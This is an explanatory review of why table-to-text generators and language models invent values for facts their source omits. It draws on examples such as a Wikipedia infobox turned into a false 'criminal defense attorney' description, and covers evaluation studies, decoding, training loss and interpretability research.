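# Why text generators invent facts that their source leaves out

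## What counts as inventing a missing fact?

Table-to-text generation turns structured information, such as table rows, into ordinary sentences. It is part of data-to-text generation, which also covers charts, time series and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts). Uses include weather forecasts, product descriptions, basketball game reports and short biographies. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) describe the goal as fluent text that faithfully reflects the facts in the input. This is hard to achieve when the input lacks a fact that such a text would normally contain, and programs of this kind often supply a plausible one.

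The Wikipedia infobox for Frank Lino is a small example. An infobox is the fact table beside an article. Lino's, in the version that researchers collected, had his name, a caption reading "FBI surveillance photo", a birth date (October 30, 1938) and a birthplace (Gravesend, Brooklyn, New York, United States). It had no occupation. The opening sentence of the article, which a human wrote, describes Lino as a captain in the Bonanno crime family who later became an informant. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, gave the infobox to a pointer-generator, a type of neural network from 2017 that can pick words from its vocabulary or copy them from its input. The resulting sentence had the right name, date and birthplace, and ended by making Lino "an American criminal defense attorney". (A model that the same team designed to avoid such additions stopped after "American".)

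In this example, the infobox is the source, which is the table, record or document that the program has to report. A slot is a kind of fact, such as birth date, and a value is what fills the slot for one person. Occupation is a gap, meaning that the source gives no value for it and nobody could infer one from the rest. "Criminal defense attorney" is an invented value, which is a concrete value written for a gap, whether or not it is true. The human-written sentence is the reference, which researchers pair with the source to train a generator or score its output.

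Gaps are easy to overlook because many tables do not mark them. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, write a table as a set of records, each made up of an entity, an attribute and a value. When every record concerns the same person, the records can be shortened to pairs of an attribute and a value. In that notation, Lino's missing occupation means that the set has no occupation pair, not even one that reads "occupation: unknown".

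### Support and truth

A statement is faithful if the source supports it. Both sentences about Lino are unfaithful, because the infobox supports neither the crime family nor the law practice. The human's addition is true and the program's is false, but faithfulness doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. Researchers call a reference like Lino's divergent because it contains information that its source does not support.

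Neither sentence contradicts the infobox, because the infobox doesn't list an occupation. Tian and colleagues' examples also include Robert I. Marshall, a Delaware state senator whose table gives his district as "3rd". The pointer-generator put him in district 41, which replaced a value in the source rather than filling a gap.

Contradicting a source can even produce a true statement. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a document which places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user who asks where the games took place according to that document. "Paris" is true and unfaithful. "Mars" would be faithful and false. Support and truth therefore combine in six ways:

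| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports it | Lino was born on October 30, 1938 | The 2024 Olympics took place on Mars |
| The source neither supports nor contradicts it | Lino belonged to the Bonanno crime family | Lino is a criminal defense attorney |
| The source contradicts it | The 2024 Olympics took place in Paris | Marshall represents district 41 |

Invented values fall in the middle row. One sentence can contain errors from different rows. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its error labels with a forecast of mostly clear skies and strong winds. The data show rain on two days, so the clear skies are labelled "contradictory". The data don't include wind speed, so the strong winds are labelled "not checkable".

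Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is an error, as Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They examined one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One model's summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not mention the year. They call such an addition a factual hallucination and would accept it where it improves the summary, because human writers also draw on background knowledge.

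Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the stricter standard in *RAGTruth*, for which they had people label nearly 18,000 responses that language models had written from supplied material. They counted it as an error if a response named a local officer whom the material did not name, or stated without any basis that a restaurant took credit cards, even if the detail might be true. They did so because language models often get detailed facts wrong and what the models learned in training may be out of date. They also tagged these cases separately, so that anyone with a more lenient standard can exclude them.

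When the source leaves a fact out, it seems better to use the strict definition, which counts an unsupported statement as invented even if it is true. A program that wrote "actor" in every biography whose source gave no occupation would sometimes be right, but it would not be reporting anything from the source. Someone who reads only the finished sentence can't tell which guesses are correct. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, find very little tolerance for unsupported content in data-to-text work, where a table may describe a patient, and more in open-ended conversation, where a system also has to be engaging.

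Even studies that score "faithfulness" do not all apply the same test. Dhingra and colleagues told their judges to count any information beyond the table against a sentence, even if it was true and valuable. Tian and colleagues showed their judges the reference as background knowledge, and a sentence passed if the table or the reference supported it. If the pointer-generator had written that Lino was an informant, the phrase would have counted against the sentence under Dhingra and colleagues' instructions but passed under Tian and colleagues'.

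A good description also needs more than faithfulness, since a program could be faithful by writing almost nothing. Dhingra and colleagues compare possible sentences about Michael Dahlquist, whose infobox lists him as a drummer born in Seattle. "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer", with his dates, is faithful. Adding that he was from Seattle keeps the sentence faithful and increases its coverage, the share of the source's information that the output expresses. Adding that his band was the Grateful Dead makes the sentence false.

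The usual word for unfaithful output is "hallucination", but its meaning has shifted. Ji and colleagues call output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it, which makes Lino's law practice extrinsic. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that conflicts with a model's training data. Their intrinsic class includes content that the input does not support, so the law practice could be intrinsic under their definitions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements, which excludes an invented value that turns out to be true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces this shift and notes that the choice of definition directly affects what a benchmark measures. "Invented value" is narrower than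 any of these terms, and applying it does not require looking up the truth.

### What a reader may infer

The pointer-generator also produced the claim that Lino was American, although the infobox has no row for nationality. Few people would object, because he was born in Brooklyn. Tian and colleagues told their judges to accept valid inferences like this one. In their written guidance, they also accept "European" for a motorcycle designer whose table places him in England. Maynez and colleagues likewise don't count a statement as invented if it can be inferred from the document, and Dhingra and colleagues ask whether a reader could reasonably infer the statement from the table.

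"Reasonably" is open to interpretation. Someone born in Paris is probably French, but it is safer to make the similar inference that someone born in Brooklyn in 1938 was American. American law made nearly everyone born there that year a citizen, whereas French law does not do this for everyone born in Paris. Niu and colleagues are also stricter here, since one of their error categories covers inferred details and commonly observed norms that the supplied material does not state.

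A useful check is how many different values would fit the source. One nationality is far more likely for Lino than any other, while thousands of occupations remain possible. The caption reduces the possibilities a little, since the FBI had a reason to take the photograph, but surveillance agents photograph suspects, their relatives, their lawyers and bystanders. It would be sensible to guess that Lino had some connection with a criminal investigation, but that would not establish his occupation.

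The restaurant records that Niu and colleagues used sometimes contained the entry "null", which in a database normally means that no value is recorded. Some models treated it as "false", so a null under outdoor seating, for example, would become a statement that the restaurant had none. Niu and colleagues counted such statements as baseless because their data ordinarily recorded a real negative as "False" or "No", though they again gave these cases a separate tag. The cautious-sounding "no outdoor seating" fills a gap with a concrete value, just as "criminal defense attorney" does.

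### How a model writes the sentence

Neural text generators generally write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For a table, researchers first flatten the rows into a single sequence of slot names and values with separators between them. Call this sequence x, and call the tokens of the output y_1, y_2 and so on. At step t the model computes

P(y_t | y_1..y_{t-1}, x)

which is the probability of each possible next token, given the source and the tokens already written. To get there, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, raises the number e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total. Every token ends up with a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence.

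Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, illustrate a single generation step with a made-up person, John Doe. His table lists his birth date as 18 April 1352 and his occupation as "placeholder". The output so far reads "John Doe (18 April 1352) is a", and the model must score candidates for the next word, including ordinary vocabulary such as "the" and words from the table such as "placeholder". The model also receives the position in the table of each earlier word, for example that "April" is the second token of the birth date. A summary of which slots the table contains can help it tell a politician's biography from an athlete's.

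If we delete the occupation row, the table no longer contains the word "placeholder", but the same calculation still gives a probability for every word that might follow "is a".

A rule called the decoding method uses these probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding adds the most probable token to the output at each step and repeats until the model produces an end marker. It chooses that token even if its probability is only 4 percent, as long as every other token has less.

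Greedy decoding also never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss a sentence that is more probable overall. Suppose that after "is an American" a model gives "criminal" a probability of 0.40 and "actor" 0.35. Greedy decoding takes "criminal". If the best continuation after "criminal" has a probability of 0.5, that path has a combined probability of 0.20. If a full stop after "actor" has a probability of 0.9, the other path has a combined probability of 0.315, but greedy decoding has already discarded it. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial sentences at each step. Tian and colleagues kept eight, so the sentence about Lino's law practice came from beam search, not greedy decoding.

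### The main datasets

Lino's infobox comes from WikiBio, which Lebret and colleagues built from 728,321 English Wikipedia biographies by pairing each infobox with the first sentence of its article. The Wikidata biographies take their slots and values from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. WebNLG pairs small sets of facts from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, with texts that people wrote to express them. Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced ToTTo, which has over 120,000 training examples. Each example consists of a Wikipedia table with certain cells highlighted and a one-sentence description that annotators revised to match the table. RotoWire pairs basketball game statistics with written summaries of the games.

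### Forms and conventions

A program can be pushed to supply a missing value in two ways. One is an explicit format that requires the value, such as a hospital form with a box for occupation or a JSON schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a record must contain. Schema pressure is the push to fill a slot because such a format requires it.

No form required an occupation for Lino, but the sentence was a biography, and the first sentence of an encyclopedia biography usually states what the person did. Lebret and colleagues quote the one for Frederick Parker-Rhodes, which gives his name, his dates, the word "English" and six occupations, from linguist to mycologist. Genre pressure is the push to supply a fact because texts of that kind usually state it. The program can still leave the fact out by ending the sentence sooner or wording it differently.

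Both terms are descriptive phrases rather than established technical vocabulary. They describe where the demand for a value comes from, but not how strongly any particular model responds to it. The two sources of demand can also act together, as when a form has a required field called "short biography".

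## What have generators written when the table had no value to give?

The infobox for Frederick Parker-Rhodes has no occupation row, although the opening sentence of his Wikipedia article lists six occupations. It does have a row for his fields of study, which include linguistics and computer science, and another for what he was known for. Lebret and colleagues gave this infobox to a simple statistical model and to three versions of their neural network. All four programs copied his name and took his dates of birth and death from the table, where they differ from the dates in the Wikipedia sentence. After the dates, the outputs had little in common:

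| Program | What influenced its choice of ordinary words | What it wrote about him |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | The previous four words, or the slots they came from | An English cricketer |
| Neural network, local information only | The previous ten words and their positions in the table | An Australian rules footballer who played with Carlton |
| Neural network, slot names added | The same, plus the names of all the slots in the table | "an english mycology and plant pathology, mathematics at the university of uk" |
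| Neural network, slot names and table words added | The same, plus the words in the table | A British computer scientist, best known for contributions to computational linguistics |

All of these programs could copy words from any row, but in the cricketer and footballer cases, the rest of the table had no effect on the score of an ordinary word such as "footballer". When the neural network had written "was an", the previous ten words were two dates, some punctuation and "was an". Lebret and colleagues say it wrote "footballer" because that is the most common occupation on Wikipedia for someone who has died, though they give no figures. The missing value also led to other invented details later in the sentence, namely the Victorian Football League and two decades, which appear as placeholders because the dataset masks years.

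Adding the slot names moved the output from sport to science, though the network used fields of study as if they were jobs. Once it could also use the words in the table, it produced "computer scientist", which a reader could infer from the fields of study. Parker-Rhodes's occupation is therefore not strictly missing from the table, and the network called him a footballer when it could use only part of its source. Frank Lino's infobox contains too little evidence to settle his occupation, so better use of the table would not have solved the problem in his case.

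*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) gives another example of a missing row whose value can be inferred from other rows. The infobox for Ozren Nedoklan has no occupation, but it names his clubs and has an entry for his years as a manager, which together support "footballer and manager". Counting missing rows would therefore overestimate how often tables lack the information.

Parker-Rhodes is only one example, and Lebret and colleagues did not count how often their programs invented an occupation. They scored the programs with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an output shares with the reference. The score rose from 19.8 for the statistical model to 26.0, 33.4 and 34.7 for the three neural versions, so more information from the table helped on average. But BLEU can't distinguish an invented occupation from a harmless change of wording. Lebret and colleagues acknowledge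 a similar weakness in training, which treated a wrong occupation as no worse than a wrong "a" or "the".

### Counting the facts in 50 biographies

Chisholm, Radford and Hachey (2017), in *Learning to generate one-sentence biographies from Wikidata*, counted individual facts. They used the 15 most frequent Wikidata slots for people and included only people with at least six recorded facts. For a random sample of 50, they noted by hand which facts each sentence expressed and whether the values agreed with Wikidata.

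The Wikipedia opening sentences they examined first always gave the name. When Wikidata had the relevant value, the sentences stated the occupation 90% of the time, the birth date 84%, citizenship 81% and the death date 80%. The place of birth appeared only 33% of the time, education 14% and a sports team 9%. The place of death never appeared. An automatic search of the much larger dataset found lower figures for occupation (67%) and citizenship (52%), but it counted only exact matches, so it missed "American" when the value was "United States of America".

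These percentages are a rough measure of genre pressure. If programs invent values because a biography usually states them, a missing occupation should produce more inventions than a missing school. Chisholm and colleagues did not test this prediction. Their percentages measure how often writers state a value that is in the record, and their study excluded the people with the emptiest records, those with fewer than six facts.

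They then compared Wikipedia's sentences with those from three programs. One program filled in templates, and the other two were neural networks. One of the networks was also trained to recover the original facts from the sentence.

| Origin of the sentence | Facts per sentence | Stated facts that agree with the record | Facts in the record that the sentence states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 5.1 | 100% | 74% |
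| Basic neural network | 4.5 | 96% | 55% |
| Neural network with the extra task | 5.2 | 93% | 62% |
| Wikipedia | 6.1 | 81% | 61% |

The human writers come last because they knew things about these people that the records did not contain. Multiplying the columns gives roughly one unsupported fact per Wikipedia sentence, compared with about one per three sentences from the network with the extra task. The networks learned from sentences like the Wikipedia ones, so they had many examples of unsupported facts to imitate, but they added far fewer.

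The templates scored 100% because they could only insert values from the record, and they had fallback wording for missing slots. Leaving a gap was therefore easy with 2017 technology, though the style suffered somewhat. Crowdworkers who compared sentences about 82 people preferred the network with the extra task to the templates for 62% of them, and to Wikipedia for 40%. But they preferred the templates to the basic network for 65%, so a program that invented facts did not necessarily write better.

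The agreement figures combine two different kinds of error. Bob Cortner's record said that he was a Formula One driver who died in 1959. The basic network made him a professional boxer who died in 2005. Both values were in the input, so this was a failure to use the source, and it says nothing about how the network treats gaps. (The network with the extra task got the year right and called him a race-car driver.)

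The record for Joseph "Flip" Nuñez listed him as a jazz musician, without naming an instrument. The basic network wrote that he was a jazz trumpeter, the other network wrote that he was a jazz drummer, and the template program just wrote "jazz musician". Wikipedia lists him as a pianist, composer and vocalist. The networks invented a detail that biographies usually include but the record lacked. A search for empty slots would miss this kind of gap, because the occupation slot had a value that was less specific than the usual wording of a biography.

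A generator can sometimes be more specific than the record without making a mistake. Barry Mackay's record listed British citizenship and a birthplace in London, and the network with the extra task called him an English actor. Chisholm and colleagues suggest that it may have combined the two facts. By contrast, nothing in Nuñez's record favoured the drums over the trumpet.

### Two ratings of the same system

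The share of faithful sentences also depends on what counts as support. In 2018 Liu and colleagues published a system for WikiBio that explicitly used slot names as well as values. Tian and colleagues had people judge 500 of its sentences and found 66.4% faithful. Filippova had people judge 200 and found 41% faithful.

Tian's judges could count a fact as supported if it appeared in the reference. Filippova's judges accepted only facts supported by the table or by background knowledge that a non-expert would have, so they would reject an obscure fact found only in the reference.

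The definition can't explain the whole difference, because the studies used different samples and different scales. Filippova's judges could also choose "mostly faithful", which they often used for inferences, such as that someone born in Paris is French. Counting the "mostly faithful" sentences too raises the figure for Liu's system from 41% to 55%.

Both studies also rated the system that Tian and colleagues designed to avoid unsupported additions. It scored 86.8% in their study and 68% in Filippova's, or 92% with mostly faithful sentences included. The extra grade could therefore explain its lower score in Filippova's study, but Liu's system scored 11 points lower there than in Tian's study even with that grade included. This could be because Liu's system often added facts that were in the reference but not in the table, although the different judges and samples may also have contributed.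 Liu's system was less faithful than Tian's in both studies, despite its higher BLEU score (about 45 against 38).

Scores also depend on whether researchers count facts or sentences. Tian's judges failed a sentence for a single unsupported detail, whereas Chisholm and colleagues gave credit for each correct fact. Suppose a sentence contains 5.2 facts, each with a 93% chance of being supported, and errors occur independently. The whole sentence then has a 0.93^5.2, or about 69%, chance of being supported. So a system that scores 93% by fact and another that scores 66% by sentence may behave similarly.

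### Language models with the table in the prompt

A general-purpose language model can describe a table given in its prompt without having been trained on matched tables and texts. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and three open seven-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr). They downloaded new data on weather, phones, ice hockey, health statistics and Wikidata entries, because the models might have seen existing test sets in training. Each subject had 100 test records. The prompt told the models to use only facts they could derive from the data and to add nothing else.

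One hundred crowdworkers marked the errors. They had to mark a fact as "not checkable" if it was probably true but did not follow from the data, which is close to the strict standard for an invented value. Although the models had been explicitly instructed not to add anything, the crowdworkers found at least one such fact in 57% of Llama 2's descriptions, 50% of Mistral's, 42% of Zephyr's and 29% of GPT-3.5's. Between 76% and 86% of the open models' descriptions had at least one error of any type, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5.

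The Wikidata results are the most relevant to gaps. Each record described a person, company, country or film using two to ten properties that Kasner and Dušek drew at random, so many records must have lacked facts that a description would normally include. The descriptions averaged 1.01 uncheckable facts and only 0.11 facts that contradicted the data. Across all five subjects, however, contradictions were more common than uncheckable facts. Kasner and Dušek concluded that models tend to add extra information when the input is simple.

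We would expect this if models fill gaps, but the count does not show which slots they filled. "Not checkable" also covers additions that fill no particular slot. In an example that Kasner and Dušek wrote for an automatic judge, the data give a television actor's name, birth date and occupation, and the text calls her "popular" and "Indian". Both words count as uncheckable, but only "Indian" fills a standard biographical slot.

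Kasner and Dušek saw a clearer case while preparing the experiment. When the data gave a number without a unit, the models usually guessed the unit. The guess was generally safe for temperatures, since nobody would mistake the Celsius values for Fahrenheit. But a wind speed could be in kilometres per hour or metres per second, and there was no way to tell which from the number alone. The researchers added the units to the data before the main test, so they have no error rate for these guesses. When they also tried putting a sample description in the prompt, the models used names from it in descriptions of unrelated data.

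Newer models make fewer errors. Song and colleagues used the same set of test records and had GPT-5.1 count the errors. On the Wikidata records, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.12 errors of all types per description. The open model Qwen3 averaged 0.45 in its 32-billion-parameter version and 0.74 in its 1.7-billion-parameter version. The older models had averaged more than one uncheckable fact per description, not counting other types of error. Part of the drop could come from replacing crowdworkers with an automatic judge, but it is large enough to suggest that the models improved. GPT-4.1 still made about one error per phone description. It dates from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may make fewer errors.

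Uncheckable facts are also harder to count than contradictions. Song and colleagues had three people check a sample of the descriptions. They agreed closely on contradictions, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They agreed much less on uncheckable and misleading statements, sometimes scoring below chance. In the earlier study, two crowdworkers given the same descriptions often marked different words, though they agreed much better on which subjects produced the most errors. The contrast between Wikidata and the other subjects is therefore more reliable than any single label.

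Other recent evaluations don't separate errors about missing values from other errors. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned twelve models on data paired with texts instead of only prompting them. In one of their examples, a description adds "moderate price range", which the source does not mention. But one of their four automatic measures compares only names of people, places, organisations and the like, so it would miss an invented price range. *FreshTab* (2025) tested models including Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek on recent tables and grouped the models' statements by logical operation. On its main English set, an automatic checker scored simple statements at 84% to 95% and statements involving negation at 54% to 66%. These scores show which kinds of reasoning are difficult, but not what the models do when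 a value is missing.

Generators have invented an actor when the table gave a film role but no performer. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026), one table contains only a year (2016), a film title (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn). The reference text adds that Alma Jodorowsky played Evelyn. The model LLaDA gave the role to Maisie Williams, and a fine-tuned version of LLaDA gave it to Colin Hanks. A third model, MDLM, wrote "Olivia Wilson" and also changed the film's title. The models could have stayed faithful to the table by writing that Evelyn is a role in the 2016 film *Kids in Love*.

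These are diffusion models, which start with a sequence of blanks and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Inventing a missing actor therefore doesn't depend on generating words in order. The study describes Maisie Williams as replacing the correct actress, but the table didn't name one. Its error categories include "entity substitution", and if the invented actress counts as one, that category mixes filled gaps with values copied wrongly from the table. People checked 30 outputs from each model and found that 47% of LLaDA's were faithful and 40% had unsupported content. After fine-tuning, 27% were faithful and substitutions had risen from 23% to 40%. These percentages are rough estimates because the samples were so small.

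These studies show that language models add unsupported facts and sometimes fill obvious gaps, but they do not report how often a model invents a value for a gap. None of them removed a known value from a record and counted how often a model supplied one anyway. Song and colleagues created records suitable for such a test. They took 100 Wikidata records and deleted properties to produce every possible smaller version, more than 32,000 records with known omissions. A large model then described each one, and they used the descriptions to train a smaller model. They did not report how often the large model restored a deleted fact.

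## Why does a conventional sentence get completed when the fact is absent?

The opening sentence of an encyclopedia biography usually follows a fixed order: the name, the dates in brackets, "is a" or "was a", a nationality and an occupation. The table normally supplies the name and dates. A model needs no fact from the table to write "was a", but English grammar then requires a noun. The model can omit the occupation only by leaving the sentence incomplete or by using a noun that tells the reader almost nothing.

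Constant Vanden Stock was honorary president of the Belgian football club Anderlecht, but the source table about him gave neither a nationality nor an occupation. In the outputs that Tian and colleagues published, the pointer-generator described him as an American figure skater. Their more cautious version of that model stopped at "was a". A second cautious model stopped at "was an American" on its stricter settings and wrote "an American politician" on a looser one. Stopping after "American" avoids inventing an occupation but still invents a nationality. It also leaves a grammatical sentence only because "American" can be a noun. An English sentence can't end with "was a French", for example.

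Even the choice of verb can force a system to make a claim that its source doesn't support. The table about Richard Lloyd had only his name, nationality, years and teams. Two of the systems wrote that he "is" a racing driver or a former one, and three wrote "was". The table did not include his death in 2008, but a sentence of this form has to use one tense or the other.

Grammar doesn't explain every case. The table for Walter Smallwood, a baseball pitcher, had no middle name, and a sentence about him doesn't need one. The pointer-generator still produced "Walter Herbert Smallwood", and one of the cautious settings produced "Walter Henry". His middle name was actually Clayton. Biographies often open with a full name, and that convention seems to have been enough to make the systems invent one.

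A system can avoid inventing a missing fact by wording the sentence so that the fact isn't needed. Rohan Robertson's table did not name his Australian rules football team. Four of the five systems wrote that he played with Carlton, although he played for North Melbourne. The fifth wrote that he played in the Victorian Football League, so it did not have to name a club.

### A worked example

Suppose the training data include 1,000 people whose tables have no occupation row and no other clue to their occupation. Every reference starts with the name, the dates and "was". In 900 cases the writer knew the occupation anyway and continued with "a" and the occupation. These people include 250 footballers and 150 politicians, and the other 500 have a wide variety of jobs, each rare. The remaining 100 references omit the occupation and continue with "born in" and a birthplace from the table.

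A model that matches these frequencies gives "a" a probability of 0.90 after "was", so greedy decoding writes "a". The next word is "footballer" in 250 of the 900 references that contain "a", so its probability is about 0.28, against 0.17 for "politician". Greedy decoding therefore writes "footballer" for everyone with such a table. If new people resemble these 1,000, and none of the 100 without a stated occupation played football, the sentence is wrong for three people in four.

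The probability of the word "a" includes the probability of every occupation that could follow it, so "a" is much more likely than "born", even though no single occupation is likely. By the time the model generates the occupation, "born" can no longer come next.

We can also work out how many writers would have to omit the occupation before the model did so too. Suppose the remaining writers keep the same mix of occupations, and those who omit it all use the same wording:

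| Competing wordings | Decoding method | Share of omissions needed |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "born", after "was" | Greedy | More than 50% |
| "footballer" or a neutral noun such as "person", after "was a" | Greedy | About 22% |
| "was a footballer" or "was born in" and the birthplace, as whole sentences | Search for the most probable sentence | About 22% |

The 22% comes from comparing omissions with footballers alone. If 218 of 1,000 writers omitted the occupation, 782 would state one, and about 217 of those would write "footballer". The second row is mostly theoretical. Hardly anyone writes that a person "was a person", so there is almost no grammatical way to omit the occupation at the point where the fewest omissions would be needed. Beam search can come close to the third row, since it can keep the "born" version while exploring occupations. But 10% is too low for any of these rows.

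Some systems instead pick each word at random according to its probability. In this example they would omit the occupation for 10% of people and invent one for the other 90%. Their guesses would be more varied but less often right than those of a program that always wrote "footballer".

A model is also less likely to leave a fact out when the writers who omit it use different wording. If some of the 100 references continue with "born", some with "raised" and some with "known", each word has a smaller share. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in answers to trivia questions. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, Saint Basil's Cathedral, about half of the total probability, but split it between "Saint" (0.24), "C" (0.13) and "St" (0.12). Greedy decoding therefore chose "Mos" (0.31), the start of a wrong answer. This splitting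 was most common in small models and in models without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

Real models learn frequencies like those in the example, though they may later depart from them. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on synthetic biographies that each gave six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned how common each value was overall, and only later learned which value belonged to which person. Once they started to learn about individuals, they also gave confident wrong values for people not in the training data. A real model might therefore give one occupation a probability well above 0.28 without any better grounds for it. However, these biographies never omitted a fact, so the models had no examples from which to learn when to leave one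 out.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the example's logic more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions that included some beyond its knowledge. They hypothesised that the model would learn one "blind guess" for all the unfamiliar questions, the distribution of answers that fitted them best as a group. In a multiple-choice test, they arranged for half of the unfamiliar training questions to have the answer B and half to have the answer C. As new questions became less familiar, the model moved towards an even split between B and C, but it still favoured the right answer on familiar ones.

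They then labelled the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar questions. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the model's abstentions no longer depended on familiarity. These gaps were in the model's knowledge rather than in a table, but the same reasoning should apply. A model can learn to leave gaps unfilled only if omissions are common among the training examples with gaps, not just in the training data as a whole.

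### Why the training loss doesn't help

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss. For each word of the reference, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gave to that word. If the model gave the word a probability of 0.28, the loss is about 1.27, whether the word is "footballer" or "an". Lebret and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in training. The occupation also makes up only a small part of the total loss, since the first sentences in WikiBio average 26 tokens.

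The model uses the table to predict each word, but the loss compares that prediction only with the reference. It also doesn't check whether the table supports the word. In the worked example, a model that gives "a" 0.90 and "born" 0.10 has an average loss of about 0.33 at that point. A more cautious model that reversed the two probabilities would have a loss of about 2.08. No other pair of probabilities gives a lower loss than the first, so training moves the model towards the writers' habit of stating an occupation, even when the table doesn't contain one.

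A different scoring rule can reverse this. Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward for its answers. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but increasingly abstained when it scored zero. In the worked example, "footballer" is right a quarter of the time, so under these rewards it would score −1.75 on average, which is better than losing 3 points for abstaining but worse than scoring zero.

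### Where the sentence becomes committed

The worked example assumes that the generator commits itself when it writes the article, before it names the occupation. Experiments with language models support the idea that a few words determine the rest of a sentence. Yeom and colleagues examined 500 full-sentence answers from a nine-billion-parameter model. The probability of the correct answer was close to zero at every step except the one where the model gave its answer. At that step, it averaged 0.92 in the answers that were right and 0.77 in those that were wrong. At the other steps, the model mostly continued the sentence grammatically.

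Instruction tuning seems to strengthen these commitments. Yeom and colleagues looked at cases where the model gave the correct answer substantial probability but started with a wrong word. Without instruction tuning, that wrong word had a probability of about 0.30 at every model size. With instruction tuning, it rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. The questions had answers, so the results show how models produce a wrong value but don't measure how often they would supply one when the fact is missing.

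Larger models may select a noun before writing the article that precedes it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Internal features (patterns of activity linked to a concept) for "accountant" were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely.

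A larger model could therefore settle on "footballer" before it writes "a", but it would still be committing to the word, only earlier. Planning could also help a model choose a different opening that avoids the missing fact. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picked a rhyme before starting a line of verse and wrote the line to lead up to it. The Qwen-3 models rarely planned that far ahead in similar verse, and neither study tested sentences with a missing fact.

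Once a sentence is under way, it becomes harder to stop. Anthropic found in one case study that internal features pushed the model to finish a sentence grammatically even when it had detected a reason to stop. An early error can also lead to more errors. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims. In separate checks, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The club and league invented for Parker-Rhodes may have followed from the word "footballer" in the same way.

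Commitment to earlier words can't fully explain this, though, because the diffusion models in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* also invented an actor. A word these models fix in an early round might constrain the others similarly, but the conventional shape of the sentence could be enough on its own.

### Stored expectations and the source

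Tian and colleagues suggested that models invent facts when they produce content words without attending to the source. Their networks compute each word by adding a part from the source table to a part from the sentence so far. They scored the table's share from 0 to 1. Words supported by the table scored about 0.6 to 0.9, while invented words scored about 0.2 to 0.5, the same range as routine words such as "born". Filippova attributes some inventions to a strong language-model component, which favours likely continuations of the words already written.

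A low score is hard to interpret when the table has no occupation to attend to, because we would expect a low score even if the model had used the whole table properly. Lino's invented occupation also seems to come partly from his table. Tian and colleagues note that "criminal defense attorney" is loosely related to "FBI" in the caption. The caption may have made "criminal" more likely, and "defense attorney" was then a fluent way to continue.

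Later studies found similar patterns in language models, mostly in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents that a search has supplied. In these models, attention layers bring in information from other parts of the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately and hold much of what the model learned in training. *InterpDetect* (2025) summarises research in which errors often arise because late feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge and attention gives the documents too little weight. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) reports that invented content words depend mostly on nearby words in the same sentence, as function words like "the" normally do. *TPA* (2025) likewise treats a large feed-forward contribution as suspicious for a proper noun, though it may be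 normal for a function word.

These patterns are correlations and can mislead. *CORTEX* (2026) points out that information from a document can reach a word through earlier parts of the answer. For example, if a biography has already mentioned Juventus, "footballer" may depend on that word rather than directly on the source table. A weak direct link to the source therefore doesn't prove that a model invented something.

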